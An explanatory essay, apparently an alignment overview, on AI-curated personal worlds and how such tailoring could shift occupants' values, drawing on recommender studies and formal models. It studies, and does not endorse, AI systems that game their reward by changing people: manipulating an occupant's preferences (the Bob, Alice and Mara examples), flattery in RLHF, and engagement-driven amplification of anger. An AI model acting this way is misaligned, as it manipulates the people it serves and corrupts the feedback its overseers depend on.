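# How AI-Curated Personal Worlds Could Change Their Occupants' Values

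## A separate world for each person, and why its occupant may change

A personal world is a simulated environment that an AI runs for one person, its occupant, and continually adjusts to that person. The idea comes from research on value alignment, which tries to build AI systems that act in line with what people want and care about. People want incompatible things, so a powerful system that serves everyone at once has to compromise between them. Some writers propose avoiding the compromise by giving each person their own world. No such world exists, so the evidence about its effects on an occupant comes by analogy from formal models, philosophical argument, and studies of recommender systems and chatbots.

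Living in an environment fitted to a person can change that person, because people change with what they experience. An occupant might come to want different things from those the AI set out to supply, or fewer things. They might also stay the same when life elsewhere would have changed them.

Those changes can be to preferences or to values. A preference is a ranking of options that shows in choices or ratings, and it can change quickly. Someone who always orders curry may switch to noodles within a month. A value is a general, slow-changing view of what matters, and it guides many preferences. Someone who values closeness to family will, for decades, prefer jobs, towns and holidays that allow it.

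### Yampolskiy's proposal

In *Personal Universes*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) divides value alignment into three sub-problems: finding out what each person values, combining many people's values in a way they can all accept, and building a system that acts on the combination. He considers the second the hardest and calls it the "Hard problem" of value alignment. He argues that centuries of moral philosophy suggest people can't state moral preferences coherently, and can't merge them without sacrificing some people's interests.

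He also appeals to voting theory. Suppose three people must share one world and choose between a city, a forest and a coast. The first ranks them city, forest, coast; the second forest, coast, city; the third coast, city, forest. Two of the three prefer the city to the forest, two prefer the forest to the coast, and two prefer the coast to the city. Whatever the group picks, a majority would rather have something else. In a later interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he made the point less formally, saying that about half the people are miserable after any election.

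Yampolskiy proposes to stop merging people's values and instead give each person an Individual Simulated Universe, run by a superintelligent AI and fitted to that person alone. The three people above would get a city, a forest and a coast. The world need not be pleasant or fair, since its occupant may want danger or competition, or to be a king or a slave. Some occupants might be biological people whose bodies robots look after, and others software emulations of people. He thinks it is probably desirable for occupants to forget that they live in a simulation. Two people may share a world if they accept a common set of values, but it then fits each of them less well, and he wants them to have a "divorce" option.

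Yampolskiy claims that the proposal removes the need for agreement. In the interview, he conceded that it does not settle who controls the hardware that runs all the worlds, or how anyone controls the superintelligence in charge of that hardware.

The proposal depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that some present or future method will learn a person's values accurately. Yampolskiy mentions inverse reinforcement learning (working out a person's goals from their behaviour) and brain scanning among the candidates, but does not assess any of them. The abstract of the journal version, *Metaverse*, keeps this assumption.

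The other assumption is that the AI will not "directly hack the agent to game the feedback score". If an AI's success depends on how well its occupant rates the world, it can raise the rating by improving the world or by altering the occupant. The assumption rules out direct alteration, such as rewiring the occupant's brain, but as worded it does not clearly rule out a long series of ordinary experiences that leaves the occupant easier to please. Yampolskiy suggests some safeguards and grants that a measure of satisfaction is hard to design and easy to abuse.

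### What the world is supposed to aim at

Yampolskiy wants the AI to pursue each occupant's "Personal CEV", or personal extrapolated volition, rather than supply whatever they currently want. Personal CEV is what that person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The initials come from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes a goal for an AI that serves humanity as a whole.

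A puzzle in the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* distinguishes a decision from a volition. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A, because his volition was for the box with the diamond.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes that an AI serving humanity as a whole should do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It should act on those wishes only to the extent that most people would share them under those conditions. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be destroyed but never agree on pizza toppings. A personal version drops the requirement for agreement, so the AI can also act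 on each person's choice of toppings.

Yampolskiy takes the personal version from *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013). That version derives from theories that Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" views, which hold that a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to pursue.

Mara, an invented occupant, enters her world wanting to compose music, which is hard, and to be entertained, which is easy. When she is tired in the evening, she picks entertainment. An AI that followed her choices would supply it evening after evening. An AI that followed her extrapolated volition would plan her evenings around what she would want if she could see where each way of spending them led, so it might keep a piano in the room.

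But extrapolation has to start from a person at a particular moment. If the AI works out Mara's volition only once, when she arrives, it doesn't take her later growth into account. If it recalculates her volition every year, each calculation starts from a Mara whom the world has already influenced. Better information and longer thought may correct some of that influence, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they will correct all of it.

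A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* says that a heroin-addicted version of himself would think heroin was a very good idea, and he does not want an AI to treat that foreseeable craving as a reason to give him the drug. He would rather have his present values judge his possible future experiences, including the satisfaction of desires he does not yet have. This rule works for heroin, but it is harder to accept for Mara if five years of serious work would teach her to value kinds of music she now finds ugly.

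Yampolskiy expects people's values to change, and his universes are "optimally and dynamically adjusting" to their occupants. He would let people play in one another's worlds, where they may discover and adopt new values, and their own worlds would then adapt. In the interview he said that he no longer wants what he wanted at age six, and he described human values as a moving target. He also lists the psychological effects of living in a "fake" world as a subject for study. But he describes worlds adjusting to their occupants' values and says little about how living in one's own world could itself change those values.

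His interviewer, Lucas Perry, came close to this point. Perry doubted that such worlds would satisfy people for long and worried that they would "jam the wheel of progress" by letting people settle into their disagreements instead of possibly converging on what is true and good. Yampolskiy replied that a private universe is optional, that anyone may stay in the ordinary world and compromise, and that people already enter fictions gladly. His reply addresses the worry that people would be forced in, but not what happens to them after they enter.

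### Nozick's framework, and the differences it takes for granted

Robert Nozick argued in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who differ need different places to live. People disagree about whether to live in luxury or austerity, and whether religion should be central to life or absent from it. The idea of one best society for all of them seemed to him "an incredible one" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*). As a framework for many utopias, he proposed a minimal state that keeps the peace among communities that people start, join and leave as they choose. The encyclopedia article describes this framework as a discovery procedure. Nobody knows in advance which community suits whom, so people find out by trying them, and communities last if they keep attracting members.

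The framework is based on a thought experiment in which each person imagines a world and the people in it. Those people may stay or leave for worlds they imagine themselves. As Bader reconstructs the resulting test in *The framework for utopia*, a world is a utopia exactly when it is stable, meaning that none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which they would rather live. The test uses the inhabitants' own standards, so nobody has to settle what the good life is before applying it.

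The test works only under restrictions, two of which matter for personal worlds. Bader explains that anyone asking which arrangement is best must hold people's preferences fixed, because the comparison has no determinate result if those preferences change partway through. Bader's reading does allow for change over time, since a different world may pass the test once people want different things.

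The other restriction is that the person imagining a world may not specify, directly or indirectly, what its inhabitants will prefer. Without that rule, anyone could imagine people who adore the world he has designed, and every world would pass. Giving them an upbringing that he knows will make them adore it would be specifying their preferences indirectly.

An AI that runs a personal world for decades could do what the rule forbids, even without planning to. Suppose that Mara, offered the door after ten years, decides to stay. She may stay because the world suits her, or because it has changed her into someone it suits. Bader recognises two cases in which people's staying proves nothing about how good a community is: they would lose too much by leaving, or someone is coercing them to stay. An occupant whose preferences the world has formed would be a third case, and harder to detect, because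 she would sincerely say that she prefers to be there.

Bader adds that, on Nozick's account, a variety of communities matters only to the extent that people's preferences differ. If everyone came to want the same thing, a single uniform community would be the right answer. Yampolskiy's proposal likewise assumes that separate worlds are worth having because people differ, and that these differences exist before the worlds respond to them. The worlds respond by tailoring, which means adjusting what a person encounters to a model of what that person wants. Does tailoring preserve the differences between people once it also affects them?

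### The loop between world and occupant

The answer depends on a process that repeats for as long as the occupant stays. Each round has five steps.

1. The AI infers what the occupant wants. It has Mara's choices, her ratings, the time she gives to each activity, and anything she tells it. It concludes that she wants to write songs and that she enjoys comic dramas.
2. The AI acts on that estimate. It puts a piano teacher in her street and a new episode on her screen, and it leaves out other things that she might have liked.
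3. Mara experiences the result. She struggles with a chord progression for an hour and then laughs for two.
4. Mara changes, usually by very little. She understands harmony slightly better, cares slightly more about the characters in the drama, and expects slightly more ease from an evening.
5. The AI infers again, now from the changed Mara. Its new estimate mixes what she brought with her and what the earlier rounds produced, and her behaviour alone does not separate the two.

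Nobody has to intend the outcome, because small changes in the fourth step affect the next estimate, which affects the next set of offers. The loop's direction depends partly on Mara and partly on the AI's objective, the quantity it is built or trained to maximize. If frustration at the piano leads the AI to offer fewer lessons, Mara gets less practice, and the piano becomes more frustrating. But Yampolskiy imagines worlds whose challenges match the occupant's competence, as in a well-designed video game. In such a world, the hour at the piano could become her favorite part of the day.

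Yampolskiy also proposes using the loop's output to improve AI alignment in general, calling the decisions of people in such worlds "a goldmine of valuable data." These data would record what people want after their worlds have influenced them.

Smaller versions of the loop are already familiar. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu describe "personalized alignment", in which a language model learns a user's tastes, values, goals and attention span and adapts to them. They fear that each user will end up alone in a filter bubble. Their article is a warning and reports no measurements. It also concerns only the information people receive, which is much less than a whole world, and users can leave the bubble by putting the phone down.

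### Kinds of change

Preference drift is gradual change in a person's preferences or values, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a woman who moves to a city for work may find the countryside dull ten years later, without ever having decided to change her tastes. Drift can go in any direction, and much of it is harmless or welcome.

Narrowing means that the range of things one person wants or does shrinks. For example, a reader who used to alternate between history, poetry and crime novels now reads only crime. Homogenization means that several people's preferences or values become more alike, as when housemates arrive with different records and after some years all play the same ones.

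Measuring how varied one occupant's days are would not show whether a thousand occupants are converging. If one housemate narrows to opera and another to techno, each has a smaller range than before and they have less in common. But housemates could also all grow more alike while each listens to more kinds of music than when they moved in.

Entrenchment means that preferences or values become harder to change, whatever their content. For example, a man who has taken the same seaside holiday for twenty years no longer listens to suggestions of anywhere else. Entrenchment is easy to overlook because it can occur without drift. If Mara wants exactly the same things at sixty as she did on arrival, her world may have served her well, or it may have kept her from encountering anything that could have changed her mind. Entrenchment is not always bad, since most people would be glad to have a friend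 who stayed honest whatever the temptation.

An observer can credit or blame the world for any of these changes only by comparing them with how Mara's preferences would have developed without the system. In an ordinary town with an ordinary job, she might have given up composing, or taken it up again at fifty after hearing a neighbour play. Nobody can observe that other life, so every claim about how the world changed her depends partly on an estimate of it.

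## What the world measures when it measures satisfaction

An AI that runs a personal world cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it must estimate it from what it can record. Today's recommender systems mostly record behaviour. An AI could also ask the world's occupant to rate an experience, during it or long afterwards, or ask what she values in general. These signals often conflict, so a world optimised for one would look different from a world optimised for another.

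### Four signals

Behaviour includes clicks, choices and time spent. It is plentiful, takes no effort from the occupant, and reveals tastes that people have not noticed or would not admit to. But it doesn't show why people act as they do. If Mara watches comic dramas until two in the morning, the record looks the same whether she loved the evening or couldn't stop. A world that tailored itself to her behaviour would fill up with whatever she found hardest to put down.

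A momentary rating captures how an experience feels at the time, so it distinguishes an evening Mara enjoys from one she merely sits through. It undervalues anything that is unpleasant at first but beneficial later, such as a piano lesson spent getting a chord progression wrong. A world optimized for momentary ratings would be pleasant but would probably include few such lessons.

If the AI waits a year before asking, Mara can judge the lessons by what they led to. But she may remember them inaccurately, and the AI has to make thousands of decisions before she answers. She will also have changed by then, and a year of comic dramas may have shaped her into someone who thinks the year was well spent. A world optimised for later ratings would favour experiences that look good in retrospect, including any that taught her to approve of them.

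Stated values are what Mara says she cares about in general, before she faces a particular choice. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of research on social media, favours asking people in advance and in abstract terms, because choices made while scrolling are more biased. But people may describe themselves as they want others to see them, and "composing matters to me" doesn't settle what the world should offer Mara on an evening when she is tired. If it served only her stated values, she could feel constantly held to her aspirations.

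An experiment with news articles shows how far such signals can diverge. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models on the answers, then gave each of 6,488 new participants an article: the one the models predicted that person would actually most want to read, the one they predicted the person would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

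The main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the "actual" and "ideal" picks differed. When offered the "actual" pick, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% for the "ideal" pick. Everyone then read their article, whatever they had chosen. On a seven-point scale, readers enjoyed the "actual" article more (4.02 versus 3.52). But the "ideal" article made them feel better off (3.91 versus 3.20), and they thought their time was better spent (4.26 versus 3.87).

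People gave all these ratings right after reading, so the ratings disagreed because of the question asked, not because of a delay. Mara may give an answer that agrees with her clicks when asked whether she enjoyed something, and one that agrees with her ideals when asked whether it left her better off. The experiment involved only one article per person, chosen from ten, so it doesn't show whether people would still welcome "ideal" recommendations after a month of them.

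### Two selves, one record of behaviour

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. The host means well but has mistaken behaviour for preference. The paper presents a mathematical model of a platform that makes the same mistake while trying only to make its users happy.

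The user in the model consumes items one after another and has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever she would otherwise do with the time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items in that session are worth nothing to her.
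- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. If it does, she goes on to the next item automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stop.

Without the impulsive self, a session would end as soon as the user had had enough, after 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. With it, she carries on past that point until an item fails to grab her. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W* and gives her nothing. It follows that:

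average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* makes the session longer and the user worse off. Raising *q* also makes the session longer, but makes her better off if *v* is greater than *W*. The table applies the formulas to invented numbers for Mara's comic dramas, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Version of the drama | *q* | *p* | Episodes she wants | Extra episodes | Session length | Net value |
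|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Stronger cliffhangers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Richer stories | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Irresistible cliffhangers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

Stronger cliffhangers and richer stories each lengthen Mara's average session from six episodes to nine. An AI that measured only session length would rate the two changes equally, even though the cliffhangers leave her with a net value of 1 and the richer stories with 7.

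If the cliffhangers were irresistible, any session she began would last 14 episodes. But in the model, her reflective self foresees this, expects to end up worse off, and never presses play. Engagement would therefore rise as an AI gradually strengthened the cliffhangers, then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users quit a platform "cold turkey".

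The paper leaves room for engagement to be a good guide in some cases. A host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad, but guests may keep eating chips after they wish they had stopped. A platform that gathered even a little information beyond engagement could start to learn which of its content is like the salad and which is like the chips.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is open to dispute, since a reflective self can be too severe and some of the best evenings are unplanned. The model also assumes that the user can go elsewhere. On a platform, the operator can learn that something is wrong when users quit. In a personal world, when Mara gives up the dramas, the same AI arranges whatever she does instead, so it partly controls *W*.

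### What feeds promote and what users say they value

Two studies of X, formerly Twitter, measured the gap between engagement and what users say they want. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024. Participants reported their values using a standard list of 19, which includes tradition, caring and protecting nature. They also installed a browser extension that collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model labelled the values each post expressed.

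The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with two other rankings, one by how often posts from followed accounts expressed each value and one by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts that expressed it. They used a correlation that runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The average for followed accounts was 0.302, so people had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values. The average for the algorithm's promotion was −0.150, so among posts from followed accounts, the algorithm tended to favour those that fitted users' stated values less well.

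The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of the pattern. The posts that participants liked or reposted tended to match their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.070). People often reply in order to object, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An objection could therefore bring more posts of the kind that provoked it, which would provoke further objections. Epstein and colleagues say this loop is consistent with their data but not yet tested causally, and their engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If the loop is real, something similar could happen in a personal world. For example, if Mara values kindness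 but argues at length with a rude neighbour, the AI could count the time she spends arguing and add another rude neighbour.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users about individual posts. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 US users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets together in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

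The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. The preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues' *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), reports that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed.

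Users rated the political tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Across tweets of all kinds, though, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher (by 0.06 standard deviations), so engagement was a somewhat useful signal of what they wanted. It failed mainly on politics, where a tweet can hold people's attention by annoying them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user had said they wanted more like them. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than the engagement-based one, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers call this a potential reinforcement of echo chambers. They found that the engagement-based algorithm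 had instead shown users more from their opponents, who wrote 16% of the political tweets it chose and 11% of those in the chronological feed.

The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and engagement-based ranking had selected about half of them. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell much further and users saw no more of their own side than before. Apparently, a system can give people what they say they want and still serve another aim, at least when they want many of the options equally.

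An algorithm can also rank a feed by general values instead of by individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set weights on the values they wanted their feeds to express. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein has warned that this kind of re-ranking might do little more than echo personal tastes, as Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports. A personal world could take this much further, because a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, whereas the AI could ensure that nobody in Mara's town ever disagreed with her.

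### Signals that depend on the system

The signals are distorted evidence about the occupant, but they are also evidence about the AI, because it decides what the occupant can respond to. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Ontañón and Zhu (2021) give the example of a film service that wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction. The service then recommends only science fiction, she watches some of it because nothing else is on offer, and her viewing history supports its mistaken conclusion.

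This can happen without any change in the viewer's tastes. Suppose Mara likes comedies and histories equally and watches half of whatever the AI offers. The AI wrongly estimates that comedies make up 80% of what she wants, so it offers her eight comedies and two histories. She watches four comedies and one history, so comedies make up 80% of her viewing, as the AI predicted. The AI could find the error by comparing how often she accepts each kind of offer, since she accepts half of both. But it can't make that comparison if it stops offering histories. Her tastes may also shift to match her viewing, which would make the mistaken estimate accurate.

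Even an accurate model of someone's preferences can become inaccurate once the system acts on it. Ontañón and Zhu describe a viewer who likes science fiction when she has a wide choice, then gets a catalogue full of it and comes to prefer documentaries. They call this the moving-target problem, and they encountered a version of it in an app that encouraged exercise by showing people how active other users were. To measure users' preferences about whom to compare themselves with, they kept the app as neutral as they could and left out competition, which may have made it less effective at getting people to exercise.

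One proposed remedy is a neutral period, in which the system learns about the user before it starts to adapt. An AI could use Mara's first months this way, but somebody would have to decide what a neutral world contains, and what the AI learned there might not hold once it adapted the world to her.

Asking occupants about their values instead of watching their behaviour doesn't fully solve the problem. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the feed can shift the political opinions users report. Answers given after years in a personal world may likewise partly reflect that world.

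Occupants can also influence the signal deliberately. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people behaved during two five-minute listening sessions. Everyone heard randomly selected songs, and only the explanations differed. The researchers told half the participants that the system would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it was for studying the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

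People who believed likes and dislikes mattered most to the algorithm used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed listening time mattered most. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't and skipped through songs faster, apparently giving up some enjoyment to train the system. Since the songs did not depend on anyone's behaviour, these differences came from what people believed about the algorithm.

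In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents described how they steer algorithms in their everyday lives. The figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the results varied widely. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they disliked because it was by a band they loved. Others used private browsing for things they were just curious about, or withheld a like from a song they enjoyed because they feared getting too many similar ones.

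An occupant who knew how her world worked would have much stronger reasons to behave like this. Mara might stop herself from laughing at a comedy in case the AI responded by giving her thirty more. Yampolskiy would probably prefer that she forget she lived in a simulation. Her behaviour would then be easier to interpret, because she would no longer be performing for the AI, but she would also lose one of her few ways of influencing it.

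### Noticing that a preference has changed

Even an accurate signal goes out of date. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate preferences related to a planned event in their lives, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, which is enough to matter to an assistant.

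The researchers used these results to build a test of whether language models notice such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one history, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks, without ever saying that her preference has changed. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the five replies usually fits the user's old preference.

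The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores understate how well the models notice change, because the test includes only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. Two narrower measures isolate the failure to notice change. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are modest but consistent across all 25 models. The models had more trouble working out what the user wanted at all from a long history.

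Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered a subset of 200 questions. With the full history, they scored 28.5% and 63.5%. Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help them. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores 22 and 11 points above their scores with only the relevant conversations. The models could use the change when it was stated, but they often failed to infer it from what had happened to the user. For a personal world, this is a practical reason to ask Mara from time to time what she wants now, despite the weaknesses of stated preferences.

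The benchmark has to assume that each event leads to one particular new preference. In a check of 60 questions, most of the human annotators agreed with the designated answer on 86.7% of them, so the inferences are usually reasonable. But they are still guesses about an individual, and some new chief executives still enjoy Socratic discussion. An AI that misses a change in Mara will keep supplying what she used to want. If it infers a change that hasn't happened, it will start supplying what people in her position typically want. The film example suggests that her behaviour may then appear to confirm either mistake.

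## How the world's objective can reward changing the occupant or holding the occupant still

Even if the AI could measure Mara's satisfaction perfectly and noticed every change in her tastes, its designers would have to decide whose satisfaction it should maximize. Mara on her first day and Mara ten years later may rate the same evening differently, and the AI's actions in between help determine who she becomes. Depending on whose ratings count, the AI may score best by changing her or by preventing her from changing.

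### A reward that depends on the person

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI observes a state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over a number of steps called the horizon. The rule that assigns rewards never changes, which suits a game of chess but describes a person poorly, because a person's values can change.

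Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward rule change along with the person. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states the surroundings can be in, such as whether Mara's room has a piano.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers whatever in the person affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
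- *A* is the set of actions the AI can take.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.
- *R* is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. R_θ gives the rating that a person in state θ would assign to any step.

*T* covers cognitive states, so the AI's actions can change the person. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so any version of Mara can rate any day, including days another version lived through. These versions follow one another over time, whereas in Kleinberg and colleagues' model an impulsive and a reflective self compete within one evening.

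The paper illustrates the problem with Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates doing nothing at 10 and showing him the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates showing them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. The AI should never show him the theories if it follows his current ratings, even if he someday becomes a believer, but it should always show them if it follows the believer's ratings. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

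They then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. A nudge would energize her, and she would then be glad of it and want more. Many people who would object to what happens to Bob would approve of what happens to Diana. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the states, transitions and ratings can treat them differently.

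In this invented example, Mara rates a day of composing 6 and a day of entertainment 4 at entry. After ten days of entertainment, her rating for a day of entertainment rises permanently to 9, while her rating for a day of composing stays at 6. The table compares thirty days of each. In the formulas, r(θ, t) is the rating that Mara in cognitive state θ gives to day t, and each sum covers all the days up to the horizon *H*.

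| Whose ratings count | What the AI maximizes | 30 days of composing | 30 days of entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara at each moment | Σ r(θₜ, t) | 180 | 220 |
| Mara at the end | Σ r(θ_H, t) | 180 | 270 |
| Mara at entry | Σ r(θ₀, t) | 180 | 120 |
| One privileged Mara | Σ r(θ_P, t) | depends on who she is | depends on who she is |
| Mara today, with no thought for tomorrow | r(θₜ, t), one day at a time | 6 on day one | 4 on day one |

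When outcomes are uncertain, the AI maximizes the expected value of these quantities. Carroll and colleagues also study three objectives designed to limit the AI's influence.

### Serving the self at each moment

It seems reasonable that the person living through a day should rate it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions earn reward) come close to an objective based on such ratings, because they add up a user's engagement over time, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

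For Mara, *H* days of composing earn 6*H* points. Entertainment earns 4 on each of the first ten days and 9 on each day after that, for a total of 40 + 9(*H* − 10). Composing leads 96 to 94 after sixteen days, but entertainment leads 103 to 102 after seventeen. Entertainment falls 20 points behind during the ten days it takes to change her, then gains 3 points on composing each day. Over a year, entertainment earns 3,235 points and composing 2,190.

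The way Mara's tastes respond to experience is another regularity in the AI's environment. A policy that exploits it scores higher, even if the AI has no built-in preference for entertainment and no wish to change her.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version as their Theorem 1. It applies when four conditions hold:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and the person has exactly two possible cognitive states.
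- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The person changes only if the AI takes a particular action in a particular state that it is able to reach.
- The change is permanent.

If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the person has changed than any policy can earn by leaving the person alone, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that is optimal for the moment-by-moment objective changes the person. This is because reaching the change takes a fixed number of steps and so loses a limited amount of reward, while the benefit grows with every step afterwards.

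Mara's case meets the conditions if the state includes a count of her days of entertainment, so that the tenth day changes her. Her long-run average rating is 9 after the change and 6 without it. If she rated entertainment only 5 after the change, the AI would leave her composing. The change raises her average because she becomes easier to please with something the AI can supply.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an AI can have an incentive to change people the theorem doesn't cover. Real people have more than two cognitive states, and their tastes often change back. Bob isn't covered because he goes back to his old self whenever the AI stops showing him conspiracy theories, but showing them still earns a total of 100 over three steps, while doing nothing earns 30. The theorem doesn't show that an AI in training would discover such a policy, or that the change would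 be bad for the person. Diana's trainer has the same incentive.

The arithmetic also depends on a 9 from the later Mara being worth more than a 6 from the earlier one. Carroll and colleagues show why this matters with a case in which both versions of a person prefer that the AI do nothing. Before the change, the person rates doing nothing 5 and influence 0. Afterwards, the ratings are 25 and 20. The moment-by-moment objective still favours influence at every step except the last, because the changed person rates everything higher. A personal world could raise its score in the same way, by changing Mara so that she gives higher ratings.

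A defender of the objective could argue that if the ratings measure how well someone's life is going, the changed person is better off, whatever she says she prefers. This argument requires that ratings can be compared between selves and added up over time, and philosophers dispute both. The ratings must also be accurate, but those an AI would learn from behaviour mix preferences with moods and mistakes.

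### Serving the final self

Letting the final self rate everything is appealing because people often judge an experience better in hindsight. Someone who hated military service may later be grateful for it and understand it better than they did as a recruit.

But this objective gives the AI an even stronger incentive to change its occupant. If Mara spends at least ten days on entertainment, the changed Mara does the rating, and she gives every day a 9, including the ten that the earlier Mara rated 4. Entertainment therefore wins 9*H* to 6*H* once the horizon reaches ten days, a week earlier than when each moment's self does the rating. Bob's AI would turn him into a believer even with a one-step horizon.

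Carroll and colleagues describe a more familiar case, in which Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes them. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

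Chatbot training may already resemble this objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses after reading them, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Each response has already affected people by the time they rate it, so flattery or an authoritative tone can raise its score. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating this as a change of preference stretches the idea, since any change happens over a few paragraphs.

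The objective counts Mara's approval in full, however the AI obtained it. Whether her approval should count for anything once she has changed is a separate philosophical question.

### Serving the self at entry

An AI that uses only Mara's entry ratings seems to have no reason to change her, because it would gain nothing from her new tastes. The objective works as hoped in the example, where composing scores 6 a day and entertainment always scores 4, so changing her doesn't give a higher total over any horizon.

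But suppose the alternative to composing is cello lessons, with the same ratings. Mara would rate a day of the cello 4 at entry and 9 after ten days. The objective now keeps her from something she would have come to love. If she picked up a cello on her own and kept playing, the AI would lose 2 points a day by her entry ratings, so it would do better to make sure she never found one. The AI causes this entrenchment by the same calculation it used to protect her from the comic dramas.

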